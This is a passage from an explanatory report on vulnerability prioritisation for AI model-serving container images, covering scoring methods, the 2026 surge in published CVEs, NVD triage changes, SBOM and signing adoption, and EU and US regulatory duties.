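| CVSS | Cache server, compression library and disk cache (tied); cluster software; model loader; image decoder; kernel; model server; encryption library; text tool |
| KEV first, then CVSS | Cluster software; image decoder; kernel; cache server, compression library and disk cache (tied); model loader; model server; encryption library; text tool |
| EPSS | Image decoder; kernel; cluster software; encryption library; cache server; model server; model loader; compression library; disk cache; text tool |
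| Reachable flaws only, by CVSS | Disk cache; cluster software; image decoder; model server; encryption library |
| VEX exclusions, then CVSS | Cache server; cluster software; model loader; image decoder; model server; text tool |

The image decoder should be fixed first, because attackers already exploit it and anyone can send the server a picture. CVSS ranks it sixth. KEV and EPSS both give the kernel flaw high priority, but the container uses the host's kernel, so changing the container image would not fix it. Reachability analysis rules out the cache server, perhaps because the program stores its message handler as an object. Ignoring the cache server would be a serious mistake if other machines can connect to it.

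A sensible team would combine the methods. It could remove the four findings that the supplier has marked "not affected" or "fixed", put KEV entries at the top, and rank the rest by EPSS and severity. It could then use reachability to decide which findings to examine first, but not to delete any. This works only if the supplier's statements are correct, and many suppliers publish none. The team also has to know which services outsiders can reach, and no scan of the image can establish that. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes SSVC, a framework in which system operators answer questions about exposure and the effect on their business.

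### More than twice as many published flaws in 2026

The number of findings will grow because people are publishing far more flaws. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the NVD, reported that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In September 2026, CISA counted more than 67,000 new CVEs for the year so far, and experts expected about 96,000 by the end of December (Greig, 2026). The count had already passed that forecast by November 14, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by then, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, and the security company VulnCheck had counted just over 100,000.

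Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. This is an informed judgement, since CVE records often do not show how someone found a flaw. VulnCheck credits only 442 of the year's CVEs, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, so that company's programme alone does not explain the rise.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4% by VulnCheck's count, so the number of exploited flaws grows in proportion to the total. Greig reports that Google's narrower count also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Google's researchers attribute the growth mainly to attackers turning published flaws into working attacks faster. In one case, a first group exploited a flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more groups followed within a week, too soon for a team that rebuilds its images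 once a month.

The NVD has also fallen behind, even though NIST added details to a record of nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025. At a conference in April, NIST's Harold Booth said of the growing number of reports that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Since April 15, 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of CVEs, which Endor Labs' *Surge in Submissions Forces NIST to Change How It Handles CVEs* lists as flaws in KEV, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. Other CVEs still appear in the database, but NIST does not schedule them for analysis.

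A flaw in a small library such as LMCache could easily fall outside all three groups. Scanners that depend on the NVD's product lists might then miss it, while those that use databases for Python packages should be less affected. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has provided one. Rankings therefore depend more on outside scores, some of which come from the software's own vendor. In the test by Martinuz and Ceravolo, CVSS caught five of the 40 exploited flaws from 2025, but would have caught only one without these outside scores.

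Fixing flaws also takes more work. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft patched a record 622 flaws in its July update and that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help with patching. In November, several large organisations had outages that rushed patches may have caused. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical has moved Ubuntu's stable updates to a two-week cycle. Teams still have to rebuild their images to get those fixes.

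Maintainers of open-source libraries have to examine the reports first. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes the effect on curl, a download tool found in many Linux images. The project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in February after receiving many invented ones. Later reports were much better, but just as numerous. Each one can take hours or days to assess, and many describe ordinary bugs that don't affect security. Once the maintainers confirm a flaw, they can usually fix it quickly.

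AI can also help defenders rule out classes of flaws by writing machine-checked proofs about a program's code. A proof can show, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. Teams might then not need to rank memory errors in the libraries the proofs cover, but each proof applies only to the property and conditions it states.

### Why many teams do not use SBOMs or signatures

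In *BOMs Away!*, Stalnaker and colleagues (2024) surveyed 138 practitioners and interviewed eight of them about bills of materials. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that only about half knew what a software bill of materials (SBOM) was. They attribute low adoption mainly to immature tools, the manual work of keeping a list up to date, and confusion caused by competing formats. Some respondents thought a legal requirement would help. The figure of one half does not describe software developers in general, because Stalnaker and colleagues recruited five particular groups, including people who already worked with SBOMs and people who worked on AI.

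The most detailed evidence on signing comes from *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, which Kalu, Singla and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They interviewed 18 experienced practitioners at 13 organisations. The obstacles to signing were technical, such as managing keys, and organisational and human, such as a lack of expertise. Even these experts disagreed about how much signing matters. An interview study of this size can show what kinds of obstacles exist, but not how common each one is.

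Both studies collected their data before the surge in published flaws and before the 2026 attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM. Those events and the new European law may have changed opinions.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most software and connected devices that companies sell in the European Union. Its reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026, and its main duties will apply from December 11, 2027.

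When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must now send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. These duties also cover products placed on the market before the Act's main rules apply.

From December 2027, manufacturers may not put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act defines these as flaws that an attacker could use under practical conditions, so a scanner match alone does not make a product illegal. Manufacturers will need evidence to dismiss a match, which gives them a reason to document reachability and publish VEX statements. They must also provide free security updates for a support period, normally at least five years.

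The Act requires an SBOM in a common machine-readable format that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies. A manufacturer could therefore list PyTorch and omit the libraries compiled into it. The manufacturer does not have to publish the SBOM, but the authorities can ask to see it. Fines for breaking the main security requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

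These duties do not apply to open-source developers who do not make their software available commercially, or to people who only contribute code to someone else's project. The Act places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", which are organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation probably fits this description. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but do not face fines under the Act.

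### US federal rules

The United States, by contrast, has loosened its requirements. After the 2021 executive order, the White House budget office required federal agencies to obtain a statement from each software supplier that it followed secure development practices. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM. In January 2026, the office withdrew that policy with memorandum M-26-05, which lets each agency set requirements based on its own risk assessment. Agencies can still demand an SBOM in a contract, but the memorandum does not require them to. CISA's July guidance describes what an SBOM should contain but does not require anyone to supply one.

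Medical devices are an exception. Since 2023, federal law has required manufacturers to include an SBOM when they apply for approval of a new device that can connect to the internet.

### Who is responsible for an inherited flaw

Suppose a company sells a document-search program to law firms in Europe. The program is built on NVIDIA's PyTorch image, which is built on Ubuntu, and Ubuntu's copy of zlib has an exploitable flaw. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company is responsible for the whole product, including the parts that came from NVIDIA and Ubuntu. It must take due care when choosing components, fix or otherwise deal with the flaw, and report it to the component's maintainer.

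NVIDIA would have its own duties if it supplies the image commercially in the EU, but these would not replace the company's. The volunteers who write zlib would owe the company nothing under the Act, and open-source licences normally exclude any warranty. In the United States, the answer depends mostly on the contract between the company and its customer.

A business that runs the same image only for its own staff is not a manufacturer under the Act, but other security or privacy laws may apply to it, and it still bears the consequences of an attack.

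The duty is harder to meet for parts that only the supplier can repair. The company can add a layer containing a fixed zlib and ship the new image the same day. If the flaw is in cuDNN, which only NVIDIA can repair, the company must wait for a fix, block the route an attacker would use, or stop selling the affected feature. A company that sells products in Europe therefore has good reason to get a commitment to security fixes from its closed-source suppliers before December 2027.
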